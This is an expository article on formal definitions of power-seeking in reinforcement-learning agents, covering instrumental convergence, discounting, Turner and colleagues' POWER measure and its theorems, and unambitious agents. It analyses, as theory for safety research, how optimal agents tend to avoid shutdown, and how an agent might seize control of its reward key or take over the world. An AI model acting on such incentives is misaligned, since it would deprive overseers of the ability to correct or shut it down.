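# Formal Definitions of Power-Seeking and Power-Avoidance in Long-Horizon Reinforcement-Learning Agents

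## Rewards, horizons and three different limits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent chooses actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to maximize their total. Power-seeking means acquiring options, resources or control because they help the agent collect reward later, whatever the reward is for. An agent with the opposite property, called low impact or unambitiousness among other names, gains little or nothing, by its own measure, from influence over the wider world. Researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of both properties. Most of these depend on how far ahead the agent plans, and many describe what happens in a limit, though the limit differs between definitions.

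### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea began as an informal argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so being switched off scores very low by the robot's own standard, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent it. Resources such as space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess.

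In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and its usual wording. The thesis holds that attaining any of several things would raise the chance of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

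The informal argument for power-seeking already depends on the agent's horizon. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future, since only such an agent has a use for its own survival. Bostrom also acknowledged that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from investing in new technology at all.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's sentence combines two claims. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals ("Goal Realization"), and the second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things ("Goal Pursuit"). Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Arguments about catastrophe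 need a still stronger claim, which a proof of Goal Realization would not establish. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", meaning that agents would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

The concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or in Bostrom's, as Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, although self-preservation, resources and information all fit under it. Tarsney quotes Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". But if power just means whatever helps an agent reach its goal, the thesis is true by definition and gives no basis for predictions. A substantive version needs a precise definition of "a wide range of goals" and a measure of power that someone can compute without knowing the agent's goal. In one influential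 attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined POWER as a normalised average of the value an agent could attain from a given state under many different reward functions. Most such attempts use the same mathematical model of an agent in its environment.

### Markov decision processes and discounting

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each possible next state and depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state (some authors assign it to each pair of state and action). A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. Turner and colleagues start from an MDP with no reward function so that they can hold the world fixed and vary the goal.

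Rewards that arrive for ever can add up to infinity, which makes policies hard to compare. The usual remedy is a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. The discounted value of policy π from state s is the expected sum

V^π(s, γ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r_t is the reward at step t. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest value any policy can reach from s, and an optimal policy is one that reaches it from every state. When there are finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy exists.

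A reward of 1 at every step has a total discounted value of 1/(1−γ), which is a rough measure of the planning horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. Later steps still count, since the first 100 carry about 63% of the total weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the smallest number of steps after which the remaining weight falls below a chosen tolerance. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1%, this is 459 steps.

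Discounting can represent a risk of termination rather than impatience. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that if the process has a 1−γ chance of ending permanently at each step, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the discounted value. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if it faced a 1% risk of termination at each step. In many problems, though, γ corresponds to nothing in the environment and is chosen by the designer.

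### A detour that pays only with a long horizon

Suppose an agent can either stay where it is and earn a reward of 1 per step, or take a one-way road on which it earns nothing for ten steps and then 1.1 per step forever. The ten steps could stand for building a tool, saving money or disabling an off-switch, none of which earns any reward in itself.

Staying is worth 1/(1−γ). The detour is worth 1.1γ¹⁰/(1−γ), because the higher reward starts ten steps late. The detour is better exactly when 1.1γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.9905.

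| γ | Rough horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Value of staying | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 3.84 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 99.48 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 200 | 209.24 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,089.05 |

Every row has the same world and rewards, and only the discount rate changes. The agent switches from staying put to investing as the discount rate rises from 0.99 to 0.995.

A designer could instead give the agent a finite horizon of T steps, all weighted equally, with nothing afterwards. Staying then earns T and the detour earns 1.1(T − 10), so the detour is better when T exceeds 110. This threshold is similar to the one under discounting, but the two agents behave differently as time passes. A discounting agent faces the same comparison at step 1,000 as at step 0, because discounting shrinks the gains and losses from a later detour by the same factor. Bostrom used this point to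 argue that exponential discounting would not by itself stop an agent from expanding, since the gains from another round of acquisition and what the agent gives up for them both shrink towards zero in present value. An agent with a fixed end date should take the detour with 111 steps left but not with 109.

This detour increases the agent's reward under one particular reward function, but it may not count as seeking power. If the far end of the road offered a reward of 1.1 under that function and nothing useful under any other, most people would call the detour specialisation rather than power-seeking.

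### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

One way to remove the arbitrary γ is to drop discounting and count reward per step in the long run. The average reward of a policy is the limit, as T grows, of its expected total over T steps divided by T. A policy that maximises this from every state is average-optimal. Staying averages 1 and the detour averages 1.1, so an average-optimal policy takes the detour even if the unpaid stretch is longer, provided its length is finite. If that stretch lasted 1,000 steps, a discounting agent would need γ above about 0.9999 to accept it, and a finite-horizon agent would need a horizon of more than 11,000 steps.

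Average reward is simple, but it gives no weight to anything that happens in a finite opening phase. If the example had a second road that took twenty steps to reach the same income of 1.1, both roads would average 1.1 and be average-optimal, although the longer one loses ten steps of income. The problem is worse in tasks that end. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if every policy eventually leads to a final state with no reward, every policy has an average reward of zero, so average optimality cannot distinguish between them.

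David Blackwell introduced a stricter criterion in 1962 that avoids this problem. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount rate from some threshold below 1 up to 1. On the map with two roads, the ten-step road beats the twenty-step road at every γ between 0 and 1 and beats staying at every γ above 0.9905, so only the ten-step road is Blackwell-optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give the standard argument that such a policy exists in every finite MDP, because two policies cannot keep overtaking each other as γ approaches 1. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. There are only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so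 there is a last crossing point below 1, beyond which their ranking never changes. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that there is always a discount rate above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In the detour example, that rate is 0.9905.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but the twenty-step road shows that some average-optimal policies are not Blackwell-optimal. A theorem about power that is stated for average-optimal policies therefore constrains where an agent ends up but allows almost any route there. A theorem stated for optimal policies at γ close to 1 also constrains the route.

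### Agents that do not know their world

An optimal policy for an MDP presupposes that the transition probabilities are known. A second family of definitions concerns agents that have to learn how the world works, and that do not assume the current observation contains everything relevant. Such an agent conditions on its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. It holds a set of world-models, each of which is a hypothesis ν assigning probabilities to the next observation and reward given the history and the next action. Each world-model begins with a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the new weight

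w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gave to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions taken, and the sum runs over all the world-models.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value under the weighted mixture of them all. No computer can run it exactly, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it more as a formal definition of intelligence than as an algorithm. AIXI is optimal only on average. In some environments another agent would do better, but none achieves a higher expected reward under the same prior, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). The theory also leaves the horizon open, because AIXI needs a discounting scheme and none is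 uniquely correct. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) treats both a version with an infinite discounted horizon and one with a finite lifetime.

Suppose the agent in the single ten-step road example does not know where the road leads. The reward at the far end is 1.1 per step under world-model A and 0.9 under world-model B, and each model has weight one half. The expected reward there is 1.0 per step, so the detour is not worthwhile at any γ below 1. The agent then sees a signpost that has probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. The weight of A rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75 and the expected reward to 1.05, so the detour becomes worthwhile for any γ above about 0.995.

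The same example shows how learning can fail. If no signpost appears, the agent stays at home forever even when A is true, because it could only find out by taking a road that it expects to be worse than staying. AIXI has the same known weakness, since it can start with a prior so bad that it never learns to act optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions added exploration as the cure. Guarantees for such agents usually also require the true environment to be among their hypotheses.

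Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, observe that one of the hypotheses of AIXI, a history-based learner, is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If reward does arrive this way, the evidence will favour that hypothesis. An agent convinced of it would take control of the key, and of anyone who might interfere, if it could find a policy that achieved this.

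### Three limits

In this literature, "in the limit" can mean at least three things: the discount rate γ approaches 1, a finite horizon T grows, or the agent accumulates more and more experience while its planning horizon stays fixed.

The first two limits are similar because each makes the agent more farsighted. Dewanto and Gallagher note that for any finite MDP, some finite horizon, possibly a very long one, yields the same policy as Blackwell optimality. But a finite-horizon agent should generally act differently as time runs out. Their example is a basketball player who shoots from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds.

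In the third limit, the agent runs for longer but does not become more farsighted. Kim and Lee's definition of asymptotic optimality keeps γ fixed and requires that, as time t goes to infinity, the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value eventually falls to a small tolerance or below. Cohen and colleagues divide time into episodes of m steps, let the agent count only the reward of the current episode, and let the number of episodes grow. If m = 100 in the detour example, staying earns 100 per episode and the detour earns 99, so the agent will stay even if it knows exactly what lies at the end of the road after a million episodes. If m = 200, staying earns 200 and the detour earns 209, so the agent will leave as soon as it is confident that the road leads to a reward of 1.1 per step.

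Definitions of power mostly use the first two limits, and the main guarantee of unambitiousness uses the third. Turner and colleagues prove that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. Cohen and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the agent's world-models, that their agent eventually plans with a model in which influence on the outside world earns no reward. These long-run results are compatible because the first is about an agent that plans further and further ahead, while the second is about an agent that keeps the same short planning horizon and learns more and more about what happens within it.

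## Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues start from the view, which philosophers call dispositional, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function represents a goal, and the optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there can achieve it. The average of that value over many reward functions measures how well the agent could do before its goal is specified. POWER is this average with two corrections.

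### An example with eight states

The paper's running example is a small map with deterministic moves. From Start, the agent can go left to A0, go right to B0, or end the episode.

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | A0, B0 or End |
| A0 | A1 or A2 |
| A1 | A1 or A2 |
| A2 | A1 |
| B0 | B1 or B2 |
| B1 | B1 or B2 |
| B2 | B1 or B2 |
| End | End |

End, which can represent shutdown, is a terminal state, so the agent can never leave it. The left and right sides differ only in where the agent can stay. On the right, it can stay at B1 or B2 indefinitely. On the left, it can stay at A1, but from A2 it must go straight back to A1.

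### From one reward function to POWER

A policy and a starting state together fix how often the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution, a list with one entry per state, in which a visit after t steps counts for γᵗ:

f(γ) = E[ e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + … ].

Here s_t is the state at step t, and e(s) is a list with 1 in the entry for s and 0 everywhere else. The entries of f add up to 1/(1−γ). From A1 there are two possible visit distributions. At γ = 0.5, staying puts a weight of 2 on A1, while alternating puts 1.33 on A1 and 0.67 on A2. From B1 there are three, because the agent can stay, alternate, or move to B2 and remain there, and from End there is one.

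The value of a policy is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by that state's entry in the policy's visit distribution. If the reward is 0.3 at A1 and 0.9 at A2, then at γ = 0.5 staying at A1 has value 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and alternating has value 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so the optimal value of A1 under this reward function is 1.0. The average optimal value is the expectation of this maximum when the reward function R is drawn at random from a distribution D. Rewards must be bounded so that the expectation exists.

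As a measure of power, average optimal value has two defects. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already is, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without bound as γ approaches 1, because the entries of a visit distribution add up to 1/(1−γ). The definition of POWER repairs both:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state. The weights on the remaining steps add to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ scales that total to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step an optimal agent can expect from its next step onwards, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. The reward function with 0.3 and 0.9 contributes 1 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 0.7 to the POWER of A1 at γ = 0.5.

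### POWER when rewards are uniform

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3.

At End, the agent collects the same reward at every step, so End has POWER 1/2. From B1, the agent can immediately settle in whichever of B1 and B2 has the higher reward, so B1 has POWER 2/3.

Starting from A1, the agent can stay there or alternate between A2 and A1. On odd-numbered moves, it can therefore collect the larger of the two states' rewards, which averages 2/3. On even-numbered moves, it is at A1 either way, and the reward of A1 averages 1/2. The odd-numbered moves carry a share 1/(1+γ) of the total weight and the even-numbered moves carry γ/(1+γ), so the POWER of A1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

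| γ | End | A1 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.667 |

A longer horizon lowers the POWER of A1. An agent that cares mostly about its next step loses little by being at A1 instead of B1, because it can choose between two rewards for that step in either state. But a farsighted agent that prefers A2 has to give up its preferred reward every other step forever.

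Turner and colleagues also prove that no state's POWER can exceed the expected value of the highest reward on the map. A state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay there. With eight rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit is 8/9, or about 0.89.

They also show that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. A1 and A2 are such a pair. At γ = 0.5 they have POWER 0.611 and 0.556, and at γ = 0.99 the difference is less than 0.001. So for a farsighted agent, large changes in POWER come from moves that it needs many steps to undo or cannot undo.

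### Seeking POWER is a comparison

At a given state, action a seeks more POWER than action a′ if the expected POWER of the state that follows a is at least as great as that of the state that follows a′. For an agent at Start with uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, going right leads to a state with POWER 0.667, going left to one with 0.611, and ending the episode to one with 0.5. Going left therefore seeks more POWER than ending the episode but less than going right, so whether it counts as power-seeking depends on the alternative action.

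The comparison can also depend on the agent's competence, because POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but you cannot tell which one, so it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They also describe two states, X and Y. Half of the actions available at X lead to one final state and half to another. Y has an astronomically large number of actions, and all but two of them lead to the same final state. Each of those two leads to a different final state of its own. With uniformly distributed rewards, X has POWER 2/3 and Y has POWER 3/4, but an agent that has never found the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 from Y.

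For such cases they define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually choose for each reward function. Under this variant, moving to X seeks more power than moving to Y. The order reverses once the agent has learned the whole map.

### A shutdown state can have the most POWER

All the numbers so far depend on the reward distribution D. Suppose D contains a single reward function, which gives 1 at End and 0 everywhere else. End now has POWER 1 and B1 has POWER 0, so shutting down seeks more POWER than going right. A similar choice of D can give the greatest possible POWER to A1 or to B1. If any state can have the most POWER, the claim that shutdown means low power needs a justification that does not depend on a hand-picked distribution.

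Turner and colleagues permute which state gets which reward in a reward function. The function's orbit is the set of all functions obtained this way. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every distribution that results from permuting the states.

The function that gives a reward of 1 at End and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of eight members, one for each state that could hold the single reward. B1 has more POWER than End in two of them, where the reward is at B1 or B2. End has more in one, where the reward is at End. In the other five, both states have POWER 0.

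The paper's definition of "most" generalises this count. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward distribution, such as the POWER of two states. Then f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂. Members with f₁ = f₂ are not counted. The two counts can be equal, as they are for A1 and B1 in the orbit of eight, where a reward at A1 or A2 favours A1 and a reward at B1 or B2 favours B1.

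If the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint reward distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, and the inequality must hold for it. The definition weights every member of an orbit equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### Why more options mean more POWER

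If the visit distributions available from a state s contain a copy of those available from a state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1 (Proposition 6.6 of the paper). A copy is made by exchanging states in pairs and leaving the rest in place. Only the distributions from s′ that are uniquely best under some reward function at some discount rate need to be copied. Alternating between B1 and B2, for example, does not need to be copied, because settling at the better of the two is always at least as good.

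The proof for A1 and B1 has four steps.

1. Exchange A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. "Stay at A1" becomes "stay at B1", and "alternate between A1 and A2" becomes "alternate between B1 and B2". Both are possible from B1, which also offers "move to B2 and stay".

2. Take any distribution D and let φD be the same distribution after the exchange. Under φD, the agent at B1 can do everything that it could do at A1 under D, for the same rewards, and possibly something better. The POWER of B1 under φD is therefore at least the POWER of A1 under D.

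3. Suppose that D favours A1, so that A1 has more POWER than B1 under D. Exchanging the states twice restores the original distribution, so step 2 applied to φD shows that the POWER of A1 under φD is at most the POWER of B1 under D. Putting the inequalities together gives

 POWER of A1 under φD ≤ POWER of B1 under D < POWER of A1 under D ≤ POWER of B1 under φD.

 So φD favours B1.

4. The exchange never sends two different distributions to the same one. Every member of an orbit that favours A1 therefore has its own partner that favours B1, and the members favouring A1 cannot be in the majority.

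Suppose D assigns reward 1 to A1 and A2 and 0 elsewhere. Then A1 has POWER 1 and B1 has POWER 0. After the exchange, the rewards are at B1 and B2, so A1 has POWER 0 and B1 has POWER 1.

Moving to B2 and staying there has no counterpart on the left, so B1 has strictly more options than A1. The paper proves that the reverse inequality then fails at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and that B1 has strictly more POWER whenever the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous, bounded distribution.

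The proposition also places End below both A1 and B1, but it compares only two states at a time. The distributions that put End below A1 need not be the ones that put A1 below B1, so the whole ranking may not hold for most distributions.

### Why going right is optimal for most reward functions

Proposition 6.9 extends the argument from states to actions. It requires that the visit distributions that begin with one action contain a copy of those that begin with the other. At Start, four visit distributions begin with going left and six with going right. Exchanging A0 with B0, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 turns the four left distributions into four of the six right ones. In the other two, the agent ends up staying at B2.

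By the proposition, going right seeks more POWER than going left for most distributions if the agent cannot return to Start after going left. Going right is also at least as likely as going left to be optimal for most distributions if the agent can reach the A and B states only by going left or right at Start. Both results hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1.

The proof for POWER is similar to that of Proposition 6.6. For optimality, take a reward function under which going left is optimal and going right is not. Let ℓ, r and e be the best values available by going left, going right and ending the episode, so ℓ > r and ℓ ≥ e. Now swap the rewards of the two sides. Going right is worth at least ℓ, since the right side has a copy of every option on the left, and going left is worth at most r. Ending the episode is still worth e, because the swap doesn't affect End. Going right is therefore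 optimal after the swap, and going left is not.

The last step depends on the second condition. If End had an exit to B1, the exchange could change the value of going to End, and going right might no longer be better.

The margin can be small. There are 28 reward functions that assign 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the other six, and they form one orbit. At γ = 0.5, going right is optimal and going left is not for 9 of them, while going left is optimal and going right is not for 6. For the other 13, both actions are optimal or neither is. The difference comes from three functions that assign 1 to A2 and to one of the B states, because the agent cannot stay at A2.

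The horizon also affects which direction is more likely to be optimal. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state's reward. If rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, A0 and B0 are equally likely to have the larger reward, so going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal. If that distribution is also continuous and bounded, going right is strictly more likely to be optimal whenever 0 < γ < 1.

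Because the propositions hold at every discount rate, they require an exact symmetry in which the copy matches the original step by step. If the path to B0 were one step longer, no exchange of states would reproduce the options on the left, and Proposition 6.9 would no longer apply at Start. The paper's results for γ = 1 relax this requirement by ignoring how long the agent takes to reach its destination. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) still permutes goals but drops the assumption that the agent is optimal.

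### When seeking POWER is a detour

On the map with eight states, going right leads to more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions. Appendix B of the paper shows that the first property does not imply the second. In its counterexample, an agent can move to either of two states. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, one state has POWER 3/4 and the other has 2/3, but moving to the state with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3.

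*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a follow-up post by the paper's lead author, illustrates this structure with a story that Rohin Shah suggested. You can start at college, which leads to two careers, or at trade school, which leads to a third and still lets you attend college afterward. Trade school gives you more power because it keeps all three careers within reach. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three.

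Suppose that each career gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and that schooling gives none. College has POWER 2/3, the expected reward of the better of its two careers. From trade school you can start the third career at once or reach the better college career one step later, which multiplies that career's value by γ. The POWER of trade school is therefore 1/2 + γ²/4, which increases as the horizon lengthens.

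| γ | POWER of college | POWER of trade school | Chance that trade school is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.563 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 1/3 |
| 0.99 | 0.667 | 0.745 | 1/3 |

Trade school has more POWER once γ exceeds about 0.82. But it is the better choice only when the third career pays more than both others, which happens one time in three at any γ between 0 and 1. Making the agent more farsighted raises the POWER of trade school without making it optimal more often.

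POWER and the probability of being optimal can rank actions differently because POWER includes everything the agent could still do after it arrives, even things it could have reached sooner by another route. The college careers add to the POWER of trade school, but someone who wants one of them has no reason to go to trade school first. Turner and colleagues also explain the difference statistically. POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, whereas the probability of being optimal behaves more like a median because it depends on how often an action is best, not on how much better it is.

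Proposition 6.9 does not cover this choice. Two careers are open immediately after college but only one immediately after trade school, so the options that begin with trade school contain no copy of those that begin with college. On the map with eight states, however, going left and going right lead to separate sets of states, and neither set leads to the other.

The example corrected a mistake in Turner's first interpretation of the theory. Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had pointed out the mistake, and Turner conceded that the example ruled out any theorem that agents seek the future states with the most resources or power. Some powerful states are "just too out-of-the-way", and where an optimal agent tends to go depends on where it starts.

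That limits what the propositions can support. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes this work, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Supporting this prediction requires showing both that an AI in control of the world would have a great deal of POWER and that taking control lies on the best route to most goals from the AI's starting point, rather than being a detour like trade school.

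An agent with imperfect knowledge or limited foresight might still have reason to take such a detour. In a comment on the post, Kosoy suggested that gaining power may be more robust to errors in the agent's world model than pursuing its objective directly. TurnTrout agreed in the same discussion that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The propositions cover neither case because they concern policies that are optimal for the true MDP.

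## What happens to POWER when discounting disappears

The propositions that hold at every discount rate require options that match step by step, because each step of delay reduces discounted value. Ten extra steps before a steady stream of reward reduce its discounted value by 65% at γ = 0.9, 9.6% at γ = 0.99 and 1% at γ = 0.999. Under average reward, the delay has no effect. Only the patterns of states that the agent can keep up forever matter, and symmetries between these patterns are much easier to find than symmetries between exact paths.

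### Recurrent state distributions

Turner and colleagues describe a long-run pattern by the share of time that a policy spends in each state. They take the policy's visit distribution f, multiply it by 1−γ so that its entries add up to 1, and let γ approach 1:

RSD(s) = { lim (1−γ) f^{π,s}(γ) as γ → 1, for every policy π }.

Each member of this set is a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. If an agent on the eight-state map starts at A1 and alternates between A1 and A2, A1's share of the weight is 1/(1+γ). This share is 0.667 at γ = 0.5 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The share of a state that the agent only passes through shrinks to zero in the same limit.

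Eleven visit distributions begin at Start, of which four go left, six go right and one goes to End. As discounting disappears, they reduce to six RSDs. The agent can spend all its time at A1, B1, B2 or End, or it can split its time equally between A1 and A2 or between B1 and B2. The set RSD_nd(s) contains only the RSDs that give strictly the highest average reward for some reward function, so it excludes the equal split between B1 and B2.

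A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share of time, written d·r for an RSD d and a list of rewards r. POWER in the limit is the expected value of the best such sum:

POWER_D(s, 1) = E[ max d·r over all d in RSD(s) ], with r drawn from D.

The limit exists because POWER changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in γ (Lemma 5.3 of the paper). When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER at γ = 1 is 2/3 for every B state, 7/12 for every A state, and 1/2 for End. A0 and A1 have equal POWER, even though the agent can never return from A1 to A0, because both states lead to the same RSDs.

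Proposition 6.12 compares two states s and s′ in this limit. If RSD(s) contains a copy of RSD_nd(s′), made as before by exchanging states in pairs, then

POWER_D(s, 1) ≥ POWER_D(s′, 1) for most bounded reward distributions D.

If RSD_nd(s) also has a member outside the copy, the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions. The proof uses the same exchange argument as at lower discount rates, with RSDs in place of visit distributions, but the condition is much easier to meet. Suppose we insert a corridor of fifty states between B0 and the pair B1 and B2. Then no exchange of states reproduces at B0 what the agent can do at A0. But the RSDs are unchanged, so B0 still has at least as much POWER as A0 at γ = 1 for most distributions.

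### Only irreversible choices change POWER

The limit also erases every difference in POWER that the agent can undo. Suppose that all rewards lie between b and c, and that the agent can move from s to s′ in one step and back in one step, both with certainty. At s′, one of its options is to move to s first, whatever its goal. It then collects the reward at s, which is at least b, and after that it can do everything that it could have done from s, one step late. The reward on arrival has weight 1−γ and everything later has weight γ, so

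POWER(s′) ≥ (1−γ)b + γ · POWER(s).

Subtracting both sides from POWER(s) gives

POWER(s) − POWER(s′) ≤ (1−γ)(POWER(s) − b) ≤ (1−γ)(c − b),

where the last step holds because POWER never exceeds c. The same argument with s and s′ exchanged gives the same bound in the other direction. This proves Proposition 5.5, the bound applied earlier to A1 and A2. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the two states differ in POWER by at most 0.01.

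If two states can each reach the other in k steps, repeating the argument along the path bounds the difference in their POWER by (1−γᵏ)(c−b). For states a hundred steps apart, with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.63 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

So at γ = 1 only irreversible choices can change the agent's POWER, and some of those, such as moving from A0 to A1, leave it unchanged. For example, an agent that can always earn back what it spends has the same POWER at γ = 1 whether its bank account is empty or full. Losing money lowers its POWER in the limit only if it can become so poor that it may never recover.

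### Where average-optimal policies end up

An average-optimal policy is one whose RSD has the highest d·r available from every state. Theorem 6.13 concerns where such policies end up. Let X and X′ be two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from s, and let P_D(X, average) be the probability, with the reward function drawn from D, that some average-optimal policy has its RSD in X. The theorem has two conditions:

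- X contains a copy of X′.
- No state that appears in an RSD from X or X′ also appears in a member of RSD_nd(s) outside both sets.

If both hold, then

P_D(X, average) ≥ P_D(X′, average) for most reward distributions D.

If X also contains a member of RSD_nd(s) that is not part of the copy, the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions.

The condition about shared states ensures that exchanging rewards between X and X′ does not change the value of any other alternative. On the map with eight states, let X be the three RSDs on the right and X′ the two on the left. Exchanging A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 turns the left pair into two of the right three. The only alternative outside both sets is End, which the exchange does not affect, so average-optimal policies tend to end up on the right. The theorem does not apply when comparing only "stay at A1" with "stay at B1", because alternating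 between A1 and A2 is in neither set but also uses A1.

Corollary 6.14 singles out one state x in which the agent can remain forever. If the agent can also reach some other state and remain there, then

P_D(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥ P_D(x alone, average) for most D,

and if there is a third such state, the reverse fails. To prove it, exchange x with the other state. Here X and X′ together contain every RSD, so there are no outside alternatives and the condition about shared states holds automatically.

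The corollary applies to shutdown because a terminal state has no exit. An agent that ends up anywhere else can never have entered it, so a tendency to end up elsewhere is a tendency to avoid shutdown altogether. The corollary implies less about states the agent can leave. A robot can pause in the middle of a room and later settle somewhere else, so the corollary implies only that it tends not to idle on that spot forever. Thorstad summarises the intuition as agents avoiding such states because they foreclose options, which is true of a state without an exit but not of the middle of a room.

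Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping its rules but replacing its score with arbitrary reward functions. In their example, a ghost kills the player if the player goes left, while the other directions lead to thousands of RSDs. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left. Each game-over screen shows the final configuration and counts as a separate terminal state, so the RSDs in the other directions include later deaths. The result is therefore a tendency to avoid immediate death, which is weaker than a tendency to stay alive.

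### A fork with nine places to stay

Suppose an agent at Fork can go to Off, a terminal state, or to Hub. Hub leads to nine rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

An average-optimal agent ends up in the final state with the highest reward. Each of the ten final states is equally likely to have it, so shutdown is optimal with probability 0.1. At γ = 1, the POWER of Hub is 0.9, the expected value of the largest of nine reward draws, and the POWER of Off is 0.5.

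| Rooms where the agent can stay | Chance that shutdown is optimal | POWER of Hub at γ = 1 | POWER of Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

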